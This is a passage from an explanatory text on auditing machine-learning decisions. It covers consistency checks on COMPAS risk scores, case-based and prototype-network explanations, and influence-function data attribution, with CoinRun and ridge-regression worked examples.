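Van Woerkom explains the conflicts by arguing that reoffending "does not respect precedence". A judge who grants bail to one defendant has a reason to grant it to another with a stronger claim. But if an older woman with a clean record commits an offence, that gives nobody else a reason to commit one. When van Woerkom's team replaced the recorded behaviour with the output of a simple risk rule, every conflict disappeared.

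No model produced these labels, so the low figure isn't evidence of a fault in COMPAS or any other model. But it is a problem for audits that use training labels as precedents. Labels often record events, such as who repaid a loan or who fell ill, and these can contradict one another badly even if every label is correct. A sound model trained on them would sometimes have to break a precedent, because some people's outcomes are exceptions to the general pattern. An auditor should therefore first find out whether the labels record decisions or events.

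### The tool's risk scores

We might reasonably expect a scoring tool to give a stronger case for high risk at least as high a score as a weaker one, even though defendants' actual outcomes may not follow that order. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested this for three COMPAS scores, which estimate the risks that a person will fail to appear in court, reoffend, or reoffend violently. They used 11,671 records and five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, sex, earlier offences and whether the person had a partner.

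COMPAS presents each score in three forms. The raw score has no natural unit and can be negative. The decile score, from 1 to 10, ranks the raw score within a comparison group, so a 7 means a score above the lowest 60% and below the highest 30%. The third form is a label of low, medium or high. Van Woerkom and colleagues checked every form of every score under three methods of choosing the features' directions. In each of the 27 combinations, between 0% and 14% of the records were consistent.

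They had expected much better, because the developers describe the scores as coming largely from regression models. For example, the developers' guide describes the violence score as a weighted sum of five terms:

- current age,
- age at first arrest,
- history of violence,
- vocational and educational problems, and
- history of noncompliance.

The last three were not in ProPublica's data. Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that missing inputs are the most likely cause of the low figures, and they use a small invented example to show how this can happen.

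| Person | Age | Earlier offences | Sex | Drug-problem score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | female | 8 | 5 |
| B | 25 | 2 | female | 4 | 4 |

When the column for drug problems is hidden, B seems to break a precedent. B is younger than A and has more earlier offences, so B's risk score should be at least 5. The conflict disappears when the column is shown, because A has the worse drug problem and B is no longer at least as risky in every respect. The general reoffending score does use a drug-problem scale that the public data lack.

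In this example, the tool is working properly and only the auditor's list of features is incomplete. But the check would also report a broken precedent if the unlisted feature were one the tool should never use. If an auditor left the hospital off the list for the pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, X-rays with stronger signs of disease would sometimes get the healthier label. The check can show that the output may depend on an unlisted feature, but it cannot identify the feature or show whether its use is legitimate.

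### Supervision levels and a conversion error

COMPAS also recommends how closely to supervise a person, on a scale from 1 to 4. This recommendation depends mainly on the general and violent reoffending scores, which are both in the data, so missing features should matter much less. Van Woerkom and colleagues used these two scores and the score for failing to appear, on about 12,000 records. When higher risk scores counted towards closer supervision, 100% of the recommendations were consistent with the decile scores.

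The result depended on that choice of directions. When the team used linear regression to choose them, the figure fell to 22%. The team's own directions make more sense here, since it would be strange for a higher risk to count in favour of lighter supervision. But for the customer data, a regression method had produced the higher figure. Choosing whichever directions give the most consistency would make the check circular, so an auditor needs to justify them independently.

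With raw scores in place of deciles, only 84% of the recommendations were consistent. This drop should be impossible. If one person's raw scores are all at least as high as another's, the same should be true of their deciles. Every comparison between raw scores therefore carries over to the deciles, and so does every conflict, so replacing raw scores with deciles can only add conflicts.

The cause was a fault in the data, which two men's records illustrate. Each cell gives the raw score, then the decile.

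| | Failure to appear | General reoffending | Violent reoffending | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 19 (3) | 0.11 (8) | −1.21 (8) | 4 |
| Second man | 21 (3) | 0.14 (7) | −0.95 (9) | 3 |

The two cases conflict because the first man has the lower raw score on all three scales but the higher level of supervision. Converting the scores to deciles removes the conflict, because the first man's general reoffending score of 0.11 became an 8 while the second man's 0.14 became a 7. A correct ranking within a single comparison group cannot give the lower raw score the higher decile.

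To see how widespread the fault was, the team treated each raw score as the only input and its decile as the decision. The conversion was 100% consistent for violent reoffending, but only 47% for failure to appear and 23% for general reoffending. They also tried the conversion thresholds in the developers' guide, which reproduced 28% of the deciles for violent reoffending, 2% for failure to appear and 6% for general reoffending. The violence scores had therefore followed a single set of thresholds that differed from the published one, while no single set could account for the data on the other two.

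As far as van Woerkom and colleagues know, nobody had noticed this before, although many researchers had studied the data and often relied on the deciles alone. The finding is the clearest success of a consistency check on real records, because the check revealed a fault without anyone knowing the tool's formula or suspecting the conversion.

The team could not establish what had gone wrong. Someone may have converted or entered the scores incorrectly, or swapped them between people. The thresholds may also have changed over the years. COMPAS might use different comparison groups for different people, but the team considers this unlikely because the two men in the example were fairly close in age, at 23 and 31. A bad conversion inside COMPAS could have affected real defendants, while a copying error in the published data would have affected only researchers.

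### When a wrong rule is perfectly consistent

Van Woerkom's 2025 thesis returns to the risk scores and works out what consistency would prove. It considers generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each input x by a weight β, adds the results and passes the sum through a function m that never falls as the sum rises:

score = m(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ).

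Van Woerkom proves that the outputs of any such model are fully consistent. The sign of each input's weight determines whether a higher value counts as more or less risky. If one person is at least as risky as another on every input, then every term in that person's sum is at least as large, and so are the sum and the score.

This makes it possible, in principle, to test a company's description of a secret model. If the records include all the inputs and contain no errors, a single conflict refutes the claim that such a model produced the scores. That claim is disputed for COMPAS. Other researchers have argued from the data that its scores depend non-linearly on age, while Equivant insists that it uses logistic regression. The researchers replied that the company might transform age before the regression. If greater age still always lowered the score, such a transformation would not explain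 conflicts, because the proof uses only the direction of each effect.

Van Woerkom also applied the test to an expanded dataset, to which another team had added details of people's criminal histories. It contains 9 of the features used in the general reoffending score and 13 of those used in the violence score. Consistency was again low, but the dataset still lacks some inputs, so the result does not refute Equivant's description.

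The theorem also shows why a high consistency figure should not reassure an auditor looking for misgeneralization. A logistic regression that diagnosed pneumonia entirely from the hospital would be 100% consistent if the hospital were among the listed features. The agent that ran to the right also produced consistent outputs. Consistency is evidence that a system applies some orderly rule to the listed features, but a wrong rule can be as orderly as the intended one.

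The check can catch a rule that uses a feature in the wrong direction if the auditor chose the directions from knowledge of the subject. If a risk tool gave lower scores to people with more earlier offences, comparing two people who differed only in their number of offences would be enough to reveal the error. An auditor who took the directions from the tool's own outputs would miss it, because statistics computed from those outputs would link earlier offences to lower risk, and the outputs would then pass the check.

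Features that interact, like rain and heat in the jogging example, can also cause conflicts, even when a model has learned the interaction correctly. An auditor has to examine the conflicting pairs to tell such an interaction from a missing input, an incorrect direction or a data error. An auditor with access to the model can then resubmit one of the cases with a single feature changed. ProPublica's records do not permit that experiment, so the cause of the low COMPAS figures can only be inferred.

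## Models that decide by citing cases

If a model decided by comparing cases, an auditor would not have to infer what caused a decision. The cited case would be part of the computation, so the citation would be faithful by construction. Several designs aim at this. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for building readable models of this kind.

### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate explanation can match a model's outputs and still misstate how the model produced them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, and both correlate with race in the data. A second model, meant to explain the first, could reproduce most of the predictions from race and wrongly identify race as the reason for them, although the first model never used it. Rudin thinks ProPublica's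 analysis of COMPAS made this mistake.

Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. The short CORELS rule list, for example, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin argues that a finite dataset often allows many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions, and that a large set of such models probably includes a simple one. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but misgeneralization arises under the same conditions. The readable model may also have learned the wrong rule, though people can read the rule it learned. Rudin mentions a network that responded to the word "portable" on chest X-rays, and claims that an interpretable model would have exposed the fault.

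Prakken and Ratsma reply that their method makes no rival predictions. This answers Rudin's worry that a poor explainer could draw users away from correct predictions, but not the complaint about faithfulness. Prakken and Ratsma add that only developing and testing each approach can show which is right.

### When specific cases defeat general ones

Čyras, Satoh and Toni, in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, study a model called AA-CBR that decides by letting past cases attack one another. Each case is a set of features with an outcome, and a default case has no features and a default outcome. One case attacks another if

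- their outcomes differ,
- it has all the other's features and at least one more, and
- no case with the attacker's outcome lies between them.

The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes those past cases from the dispute. The model returns the default outcome if the default case survives (belongs to the grounded extension), and the opposite outcome otherwise.

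In the paper's example, Bob wants £800 to £900 a month for a small room with its own bathroom, in an open-plan flat with a gym in the building. The default outcome is that the price is reasonable. A past case in which a small room rented for less attacks that default. But a small room with its own bathroom and a small room in an open-plan flat both rented within Bob's range, and these two cases attack the first. No case attacks them, so the default stands. Adding a case in which a small room with both advantages rented outside the range would defeat both of Bob's supporting cases and reverse the outcome.

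The coin example shows how this kind of faithfulness helps an auditor. The model has two training cases. {C, R}, a coin at the right-hand end, has the outcome "go", and the default case, { }, has the outcome "do not go". When AA-CBR is given {C}, a coin elsewhere, the new case lacks R, so it defeats the only precedent for going and the model outputs "do not go". The output for {R} is the same. The model has therefore learned to go only where both features are present, which is wrong if the designers wanted the coin. Readability did not prevent the model from learning this rule, but an auditor can work the rule out from the cases and the attack rules without running the model. The printed argument for {C} also shows the real cause of the decision, since it rejects the precedent because the coin was not at the right-hand end.

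Prakken and Ratsma object that AA-CBR does not record which outcome each feature favours. Čyras and colleagues themselves add a case in which a small room with both advantages rented within Bob's range despite being next to a motorway. A lawyer would argue that a room without that drawback should rent for at least as much, but AA-CBR discards the precedent because Bob's room is not next to a motorway. AA-CBR also treats cases as contradictory only if their features are identical, so it misses others that count as conflicts under the result model.

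Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, apply AA-CBR to ordinary tables. They train a decision tree and use its tests, such as "aged 21 or under", as the features. The resulting model predicted reoffending in the COMPAS records with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for decision trees, and had about 91% fewer nodes on average.

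On the welfare-benefit data, the model scored 99.5%, against 99.6%. But these were ordinary cases, on which a model can score almost as well while ignoring two of the six conditions. Paulino-Passos and Toni left it to others to evaluate the rationale thoroughly. Their sample explanation lists five features of each applicant, but not distance or patient type. The omission may only reflect how they drew the figure, which would be easy to check with a readable model.

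### A classifier that may have no answer

To turn AF-CBA into a classifier, Peters and colleagues play its argument game once for each outcome. They leave out the empty compensation, which would guarantee a win. If the proponent can win for only one outcome, the classifier chooses that outcome. If the proponent can win for both or neither, the classifier chooses the more common outcome in the data.

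The table gives averages from cross-validation, for the version in which preferences between features apply only under certain conditions.

| | Applicants | Telephone customers | Terrorist incidents | COMPAS (reoffending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the more common outcome | 92% | 73% | 95% | 66% |
| Accuracy of decision tree | 89% | 73% | 98% | 64% |
| Accuracy of random forest | 92% | 79% | 98% | 66% |
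| Accuracy of AF-CBA | 92% | 77% | 95% | 67% |
| Precedent supports one outcome | 86% | 71% | 76% | 14% |
| Precedent supports both | 12% | 16% | 12% | 86% |

AF-CBA was little or no more accurate than always choosing the more common outcome, except with the customers. The methods differ more clearly on a correlation measure where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. On the terrorist incidents, AF-CBA scored 0.38 and the decision tree 0.80, but on the applicants AF-CBA led by 0.46 to 0.28. With a simpler set of preferences that apply everywhere, precedent supported a single outcome for only 3% of the COMPAS cases.

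AF-CBA did better where precedent was one-sided. On the 14% of COMPAS cases in the table, it was right 75% of the time, against 71% for the random forest and 66% for the decision tree. An auditor could reasonably trust such decisions more than the others, but COMPAS has few of them, which fits the earlier finding that records of reoffending often contradict one another.

For the other 86%, the claim of faithfulness fails because the proponent had a winning argument for each outcome, and the tie-break selected the more common one. If a user sees only the argument for the chosen outcome, the cited case looks like the cause, but the same person with the same precedents would have received the opposite outcome if that had been more common. A faithful explanation has to include the tie-break. The preferences also come from the importance scores of a separate opaque model, and Peters and colleagues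 acknowledge that this leaves a black box in the process.

The paper claims that the arguments are simpler than decision trees. On COMPAS, an argument had 72 branches on average, and the decision tree had 1,993 leaves. But each argument explains only one decision, while the tree is the whole model. Following one decision through the tree takes about 15 steps.

### Prototype networks

AA-CBR and AF-CBA need a list of features, which is hard to write for photographs. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues designed ProtoPNet, a network that learns which parts of training images to use as precedents. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

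The network first converts a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, in which each cell is a list of numbers describing a patch of the image. It also stores ten prototypes for each species, each a list of the same length. For a prototype p and a cell z, the similarity is

log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)),

where ‖z − p‖ is the distance between the two lists and ε is a small constant. The network keeps each prototype's best match in the photograph, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results for each species. During training, the method replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of its species, so a user can look at it. In one example, the network identified a red-bellied woodpecker partly because its head and wing resembled prototypes, with similarities of 6.5 and 4.4. Accuracy was 76% to 80%, at most 3.5 points below the same networks without prototypes.

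Rudin, who helped design ProtoPNet, calls these explanations the model's actual computations. That is true of the similarity scores, but the user sees two pictures while the network compares two lists of numbers. The display doesn't show which property of the patches made the lists similar. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, adds that the image regions used to compute these lists are large and overlap. A list may therefore reflect parts of the image outside the displayed patch.

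### Matching on the wrong feature

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, planted a misleading feature in the bird photographs. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their training images as JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely notice. Three prototype networks then scored 80% to 82% when test images of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% on the original test images. The images of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the first 100, where accuracy must have dropped by roughly 60 to 70 points.

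The explanations did not reveal this. The network matched parts of the bird in a compressed image to prototypes that a person would also find similar, but it rated them much less similar when given the uncompressed version. The prototype combined a part of a bird with compression marks, as the precedent in CoinRun combined a coin with the right-hand end of the level, and a person looking at the picture could not tell which of the two mattered.

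In another experiment, the team added invisible noise to an image of a bird. The network still named the right species, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. This sort of manipulation worked on 99.5% of the images tested for one network and 93% for another. Because it requires deliberate tampering, the compression result is more relevant to misgeneralization.

Compressing a random half of each species' training images largely removed the compression problem, with accuracy of 75% to 78% on both kinds of test image. But only someone who already suspects compression would do this. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a method for explaining the prototypes themselves, which brings back the after-the-fact explanation that the design was meant to replace.

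Prototypes are much more useful when the wrong feature is visible and has a definite place in the image. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, give the example of a blue square on every training image of one bird species, the crested auklet. The network learns the square as a prototype. A person looks at each prototype alongside the training images that match it best, and marks bad prototypes as forbidden. Further training penalises prototypes that resemble the forbidden ones, and the process repeats until the person finds no more bad prototypes.

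This helps an audit because the reviewer can spot the square without any image of an auklet that lacks it. Bontempelli and colleagues also report that text on lung scans can turn up as a prototype, which supports Rudin's claim about the word on the X-rays. However, *Deep Prototype Learning* still lists text markers, image edges and coloured marks on skin among the features that medical prototypes pick up. Its remedies include masking everything except the lesion before computing the prototypes and setting the weights of bad prototypes to zero, both of which require somebody to know which features the model should use.

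### Explanations that leave out too much

An explanation that shows only a prototype network's strongest matches can also mislead. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
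|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, while image 2 scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The network therefore labels image 1 a royal and image 2 an emperor. The strongest match in both images is the royal's beak, so a user who sees only that match gets the same explanation for both labels.

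Soria and colleagues instead look for a set of matches that guarantees the prediction, so that any image satisfying the explanation must receive the same label. For image 1, the two strongest matches are enough, because every other similarity can then be at most 3 and royal still wins by 95 to 81 in the worst case. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the approach to newer prototype networks with different components. These guarantees fix the omission, but they apply to the network's internal lists of numbers. With the compressed birds, even a complete explanation would still show parts of birds and give no information about compression.

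### Twin systems

In a twin system, a neural network makes the predictions and a separate case-based model explains them using the same data. The case-based model uses the network's feature weights to find the most similar past cases, such as earlier sales of houses like the one whose price the network predicted. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, checked 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct systems of this kind. The explanation still comes after the prediction, and Keane and Kenny note that it works only if the weights closely reflect what the network computes.

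One way to get the weights is to set a feature to zero throughout the training data and measure how much the predictions change. For the agent that learned to run right, removing R from {C, R} would change the decision and removing C would not. The weights would reveal its rule because calculating them creates the cases that training lacked. The cited precedent would still be a coin at the right-hand end, which fits either rule. The calculation is easy here because C and R are separate entries in a table, but an agent that sees only pixels has no single input that an auditor could set to zero to remove the coin.

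## How influence functions trace a decision to training data

Data attribution usually aims to estimate how a model's output would change if the model were retrained without one training example. This effect is separate from the example's value as a precedent, because a training case can be an excellent precedent for a decision and still have had no effect on the model that made it.

A direct answer requires a new training run for every example, which takes far too much computation for large models. Statisticians developed an approximation, the influence function, in the 1970s. Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

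### Deriving the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on an example z, a number that rises as the model fits z less well. The derivation assumes that training finds the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

Let z′ be the query, meaning the focus case together with the output of interest, and let θ₋z be the parameters that retraining without z would produce. The effect of removing z is

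L(z′, θ₋z) − L(z′, θ*).

If this is positive, the model fits the query worse without z, so z was helping. The derivation in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) can be summarized in four steps.

1. Change the weight of z by a small amount ε instead of removing it, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/n would remove z completely.
2. At the new minimum, θ_ε, the gradient is zero. (The gradient, written ∇, lists the slope of a function with respect to each parameter.) Therefore ∇J(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
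3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H(dθ_ε/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*. The parameters therefore shift at the rate dθ_ε/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*) as z gains weight.
4. Multiply this rate by −1/n to estimate the shift from removing z, and by the gradient of the query's loss to convert the shift into a change in loss.

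The result is

effect of removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The gradient on the right belongs to the training example z and measures how strongly, and in which direction, z was pulling on the parameters. If the model fits an example almost perfectly, this gradient is close to zero, so the example has little influence. Outliers, which the model fits badly, can have a lot of influence.

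The inverse Hessian in the middle accounts for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other examples to the removal of z. If the other examples vary little in some direction, the parameters can move that way without fitting those examples much worse, so removing z has a larger effect. The query's gradient, on the left, picks out the part of the shift that affects the query.

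Leaving out the Hessian can reverse the sign of a training image's estimated influence. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training image of a 7 would appear to help the model recognise a new 7. When the Hessian is included, many of them turn out to do harm. Arguments from precedent have no equivalent of these harmful examples, because a precedent never counts against the outcome it received.

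Any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as a prediction, can replace the query's loss. Koh and Liang also derive a version that estimates the effect of changing a training example's features instead of removing the example. They tested it on a model that predicted hospital readmissions, trained on about 20,000 patients after 20 of the 24 children had been removed from the data. The four remaining children had an unusually large influence on an error about another child, and the feature recording that a patient was a child contributed significantly to that influence. This version can therefore help identify which features made a training case influential, provided that the features have names.

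### A regression with a coin

CoinRun, reduced to the factors C (the coin is here) and R (this is the right-hand end), is small enough to calculate by hand. Let the model's score for going to a place be w_C·C + w_R·R, with no constant term. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

½ Σ (score − target)² + ½ (w_C² + w_R²),

where the second part is a penalty on large weights, here with strength 1.

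Suppose the only training case is a coin at the right-hand end, (1, 1), with a target of 1 for "go". The weights are then (1/3, 1/3), because the case and the penalty are both symmetric in the two features. The other kind of training case in CoinRun, an empty place with a target of 0, would not change the weights, since both its features are zero. The model gives a score of 1/3 both to a coin elsewhere, (1, 0), and to the right-hand end without a coin, (0, 1). Without the training case, both scores would be zero. The case therefore has the same influence on both scores, so an auditor cannot use that influence to determine which feature the model learned.

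If the learner's penalty on the coin's weight were four times as large, perhaps because coins are hard to pick out in an image, the weights would be (1/9, 4/9). The same case would then account for a score of 1/9 at the coin and 4/9 at the right-hand end. Attribution can therefore reveal a learner's bias, which an argument based only on the training cases cannot. But in this example the auditor could have read the same two numbers directly from the model's outputs. A list of the most influential cases would also be the same for both queries, since there is only one case.

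Next, we restore the equal penalties and add a second training case, a coin away from the right-hand end, (1, 0), with a target of 1. The weights become (0.6, 0.2), which raises the score for {C} from 0.33 to 0.6 and lowers the score for {R} from 0.33 to 0.2. The table shows the effect of removing either case and refitting the model, with the influence function's estimate in brackets.

| Case removed | Score for {C}, now 0.6 | Score for {R}, now 0.2 |
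|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end, (1, 1) | falls by 0.10 (0.04) | falls by 0.20 (0.08) |
| Coin elsewhere, (1, 0) | falls by 0.27 (0.16) | rises by 0.13 (0.08) |

The new case lowers the score for {R} because the coin now accounts for more of the target in the original case and leaves less for position to explain. Under the result model, by contrast, the new case is a precedent that forces the agent to go to {C}, but {R} remains a hard case.

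The estimates have the right signs but are much too small. With only the original case, the query gradient for {C} is (1, 0), the training gradient is −⅓(1, 1), and the formula predicts a fall of 1/9 when the true fall is 1/3. (The factor 1/n disappears because this regression adds up the losses instead of averaging them.) This happens because the formula uses the Hessian of the full dataset, including the case being removed. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) analyses an estimate that recalculates the Hessian without the removed cases, which takes more computation but is exact for squared errors, as in this example. In a dataset with thousands of examples, removing one usually changes the Hessian so little that the two estimates nearly agree.

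### Other attribution methods

For a large network, the Hessian is too big to compute, let alone invert. The solution that takes the least computation is to leave it out and measure only the similarity between the training example's gradient and the query's. Sindlinger and colleagues call this GradSim. They also scale the gradients to the same length, so that a few examples with very large gradients do not dominate the ranking.

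K-FAC approximates the curvature by replacing the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and ignoring interactions between the network's layers. It builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. This works only to the extent that inputs and gradients are statistically independent. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses a refined version of K-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

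Datamodels attribute a network's output to training examples without using gradients. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained many networks on random subsets of the data and recorded each network's output for the query. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were present, and each example's coefficient is its attribution score. For one collection of 50,000 small images, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. The scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce, so they may not fit the one network an auditor has to examine.

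Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, aim for similar accuracy from a handful of networks. Their method

1. approximates the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values,
2. compresses the gradients by random projection,
3. applies a known formula for removing one case from a logistic regression,
4. averages the results over several networks trained on random subsets, and
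5. shrinks all the scores towards zero, so that the smallest disappear.

Other methods follow the training run itself. For each step that used a given example, TracIn multiplies the learning rate by the similarity between the example's gradient and the query's gradient at that step, then adds up the products to get a score. Unrolled differentiation is more thorough because it tracks how a small change in an example's weight would carry through every later update. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) say in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that it tends to work better than influence functions but takes more computation. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long training, even if the loss has many minima. This may explain why the formula for influence functions sometimes works for networks that violate its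 original assumptions.

Some methods assume that a training example is influential if it resembles the query, either in its wording or in the network's internal activity, without estimating the effect of training. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods of four kinds and found little agreement between kinds. A report that names the "most influential" cases therefore means little unless it also names the method.

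### Theoretical objections

The original derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Developers often stop training early, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse. The standard remedy, called damping, adds a small positive number λ to the Hessian's diagonal, but this changes what the formula estimates.

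Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trace the gap between the estimates and real retraining to five sources:

- retraining starts from fresh parameters, whereas the formula describes a small shift from the trained ones,
- damping holds the parameters near their trained values,
- if training stopped early, further training changes the model whether or not anyone removes an example,
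- the formula treats a curved response as a straight line, and
- software can only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the gap in their experiments. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. Start from the trained parameters θˢ and minimise

(1/n) Σ D(new prediction, trained prediction) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

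where D measures how far the model's prediction for each training example has moved. In other words, make the model fit z worse while disturbing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. In one small image classifier, the estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the answer to this question and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents this reformulation as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

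The new question is less useful for detecting misgeneralization. An agent that pursues the coin and one that runs to the right behave alike on every CoinRun training level, so the term that preserves predictions barely distinguishes them. The penalty for changing the parameters keeps the answer close to whichever rule the agent has already learned. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether retraining from scratch without a given level would have produced the other rule.

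Randomness in training also makes decisions harder to trace. Two networks trained on the same data from different random seeds can behave differently, and Park and colleagues point out that the training data cannot, by definition, explain the difference. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond by treating a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and estimating how an example changes the whole distribution. In a small regression, removing one example moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. If some runs on a dataset learned to pursue the coin and others to run right, this approach could in principle identify the examples that change how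 likely each outcome is, but it could not establish which rule a particular deployed agent had learned.

Influence scores for single examples can miss the effect of a group, even in a simple model. Suppose the ridge regression has 100 identical cases of a coin at the right-hand end. Each weight is then 100/201, or about 0.4975. Removing one case lowers each weight by only 0.000025, and 100 times that is 0.0025. But removing all 100 cases lowers each weight by 0.4975, to zero. Someone who looked at one case at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. CoinRun had 100,000 training levels with the coin in the same place, so single-level scores could easily fail to show where the agent's fault came from.

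Most attribution methods score a group by adding up its members' scores. Koh and colleagues show that influence functions underestimate the effect of removing several copies of one example, although the estimates still ranked groups well in their tests on logistic regression. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to the formula, which improved the estimates for linear models.

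Finding the most influential group of examples is even harder. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that examples can amplify or cancel one another's effects. According to *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026), ranking examples individually can miss a member of the most influential set. Building the set one example at a time can also fail, because the best first choice may not belong to the best larger set.

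Reinforcement learning complicates this because the agent's behaviour produces its later training data. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways of asking what would have happened if the agent had not learned from one experience. We can replay the recorded later experiences to the altered agent, or let it act again and collect new ones. Rege gives an example, with an agent that repeatedly chooses between options, in which the experience helped by one measure and did harm by the other. Rege also proves that even complete knowledge of the replay effects does not, in general, determine the effect of letting the agent act again. To explain why an agent like the one in CoinRun learned to run right, we need the effect of letting it act again, but standard attribution methods assume that the later data stay fixed.

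### Influence contrast and distinguishing

A training sentence might influence a model's response to "Paris is in France" because it states the fact, or merely because it mentions Paris, and even an exact influence score would not show which. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore use an influence contrast. For a training example z,

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻),

where I is the influence score, s⁺ is a query with the property of interest and s⁻ is a matched alternative without it. One of their pairs consists of "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Influence that comes from the words the two sentences share should largely cancel out, leaving the part that depends on the choice of pronoun.

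In the regression, we can use {C} and {R} as the matched pair and measure influence by the effect on the score for going. When the coin at the right-hand end is the only training case, its contrast is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so it favors neither feature. When we add a case with the coin elsewhere, the new case has a contrast of 0.27 + 0.13 = 0.40, and the original case has a contrast of 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. The contrasts show that the new case led the model to prefer the coin.

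Distinguishing also isolates a difference, but between the precedent and the focus case. The influence contrast measures whether a training case affected two queries differently. In the one-case regression, an opponent can distinguish {C, R} from {R} by the missing coin, even though the contrast of {C, R} is zero. People who know the game would accept that the missing coin matters, but the model did not learn from the training case to rank the coin above position.

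Like distinguishing a precedent, the contrast requires somebody to think of the relevant difference. An auditor who has not thought of position will not pair {C} with {R}. Sindlinger and colleagues add that ranking examples by the contrast requires knowing which member of the pair is correct, and that ordinary uses of attribution provide neither the pair nor the correct member.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution for a single query tends to return examples with similar wording, even when the user cares about a general trait such as flattery. They find a direction v in the network's internal activity that tracks the trait, for instance by training a simple classifier on that activity. They then replace the gradient of the query's loss in the influence formula with the gradient of the activity along v. The scores estimate how each training example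 affected the activity along v, so their usefulness depends on how well v tracks the trait.

### Precedent arguments and attribution compared

| | Precedent arguments | Data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claim made | A past case supports this output, given certain assumptions about which differences matter | Removing a training example would change this output by about a certain amount |
| Access needed | Decided cases, the model's output, and a list of features with their directions | Training examples, plus either the model's gradients or enough computing power to train many models |
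| Role of named features | Essential, because the argument compares cases feature by feature | Unnecessary for a score, but necessary for choosing a matched pair or a concept |
| Treatment of opposing cases | The opponent cites them as counterexamples and the proponent must answer them | They usually receive scores of the opposite sign, which the method adds to the rest; a case with the same label can also oppose the output |
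| How it can be wrong | The list omits a feature or gives it the wrong direction, a reader accepts a bad assumption, or the argument has nothing to do with the cause | The estimate differs from real retraining, single scores miss a group's effect, or a reader credits the wrong feature of an influential case |

(The access row describes the gradient and retraining methods. Methods that compare only wording need neither.)

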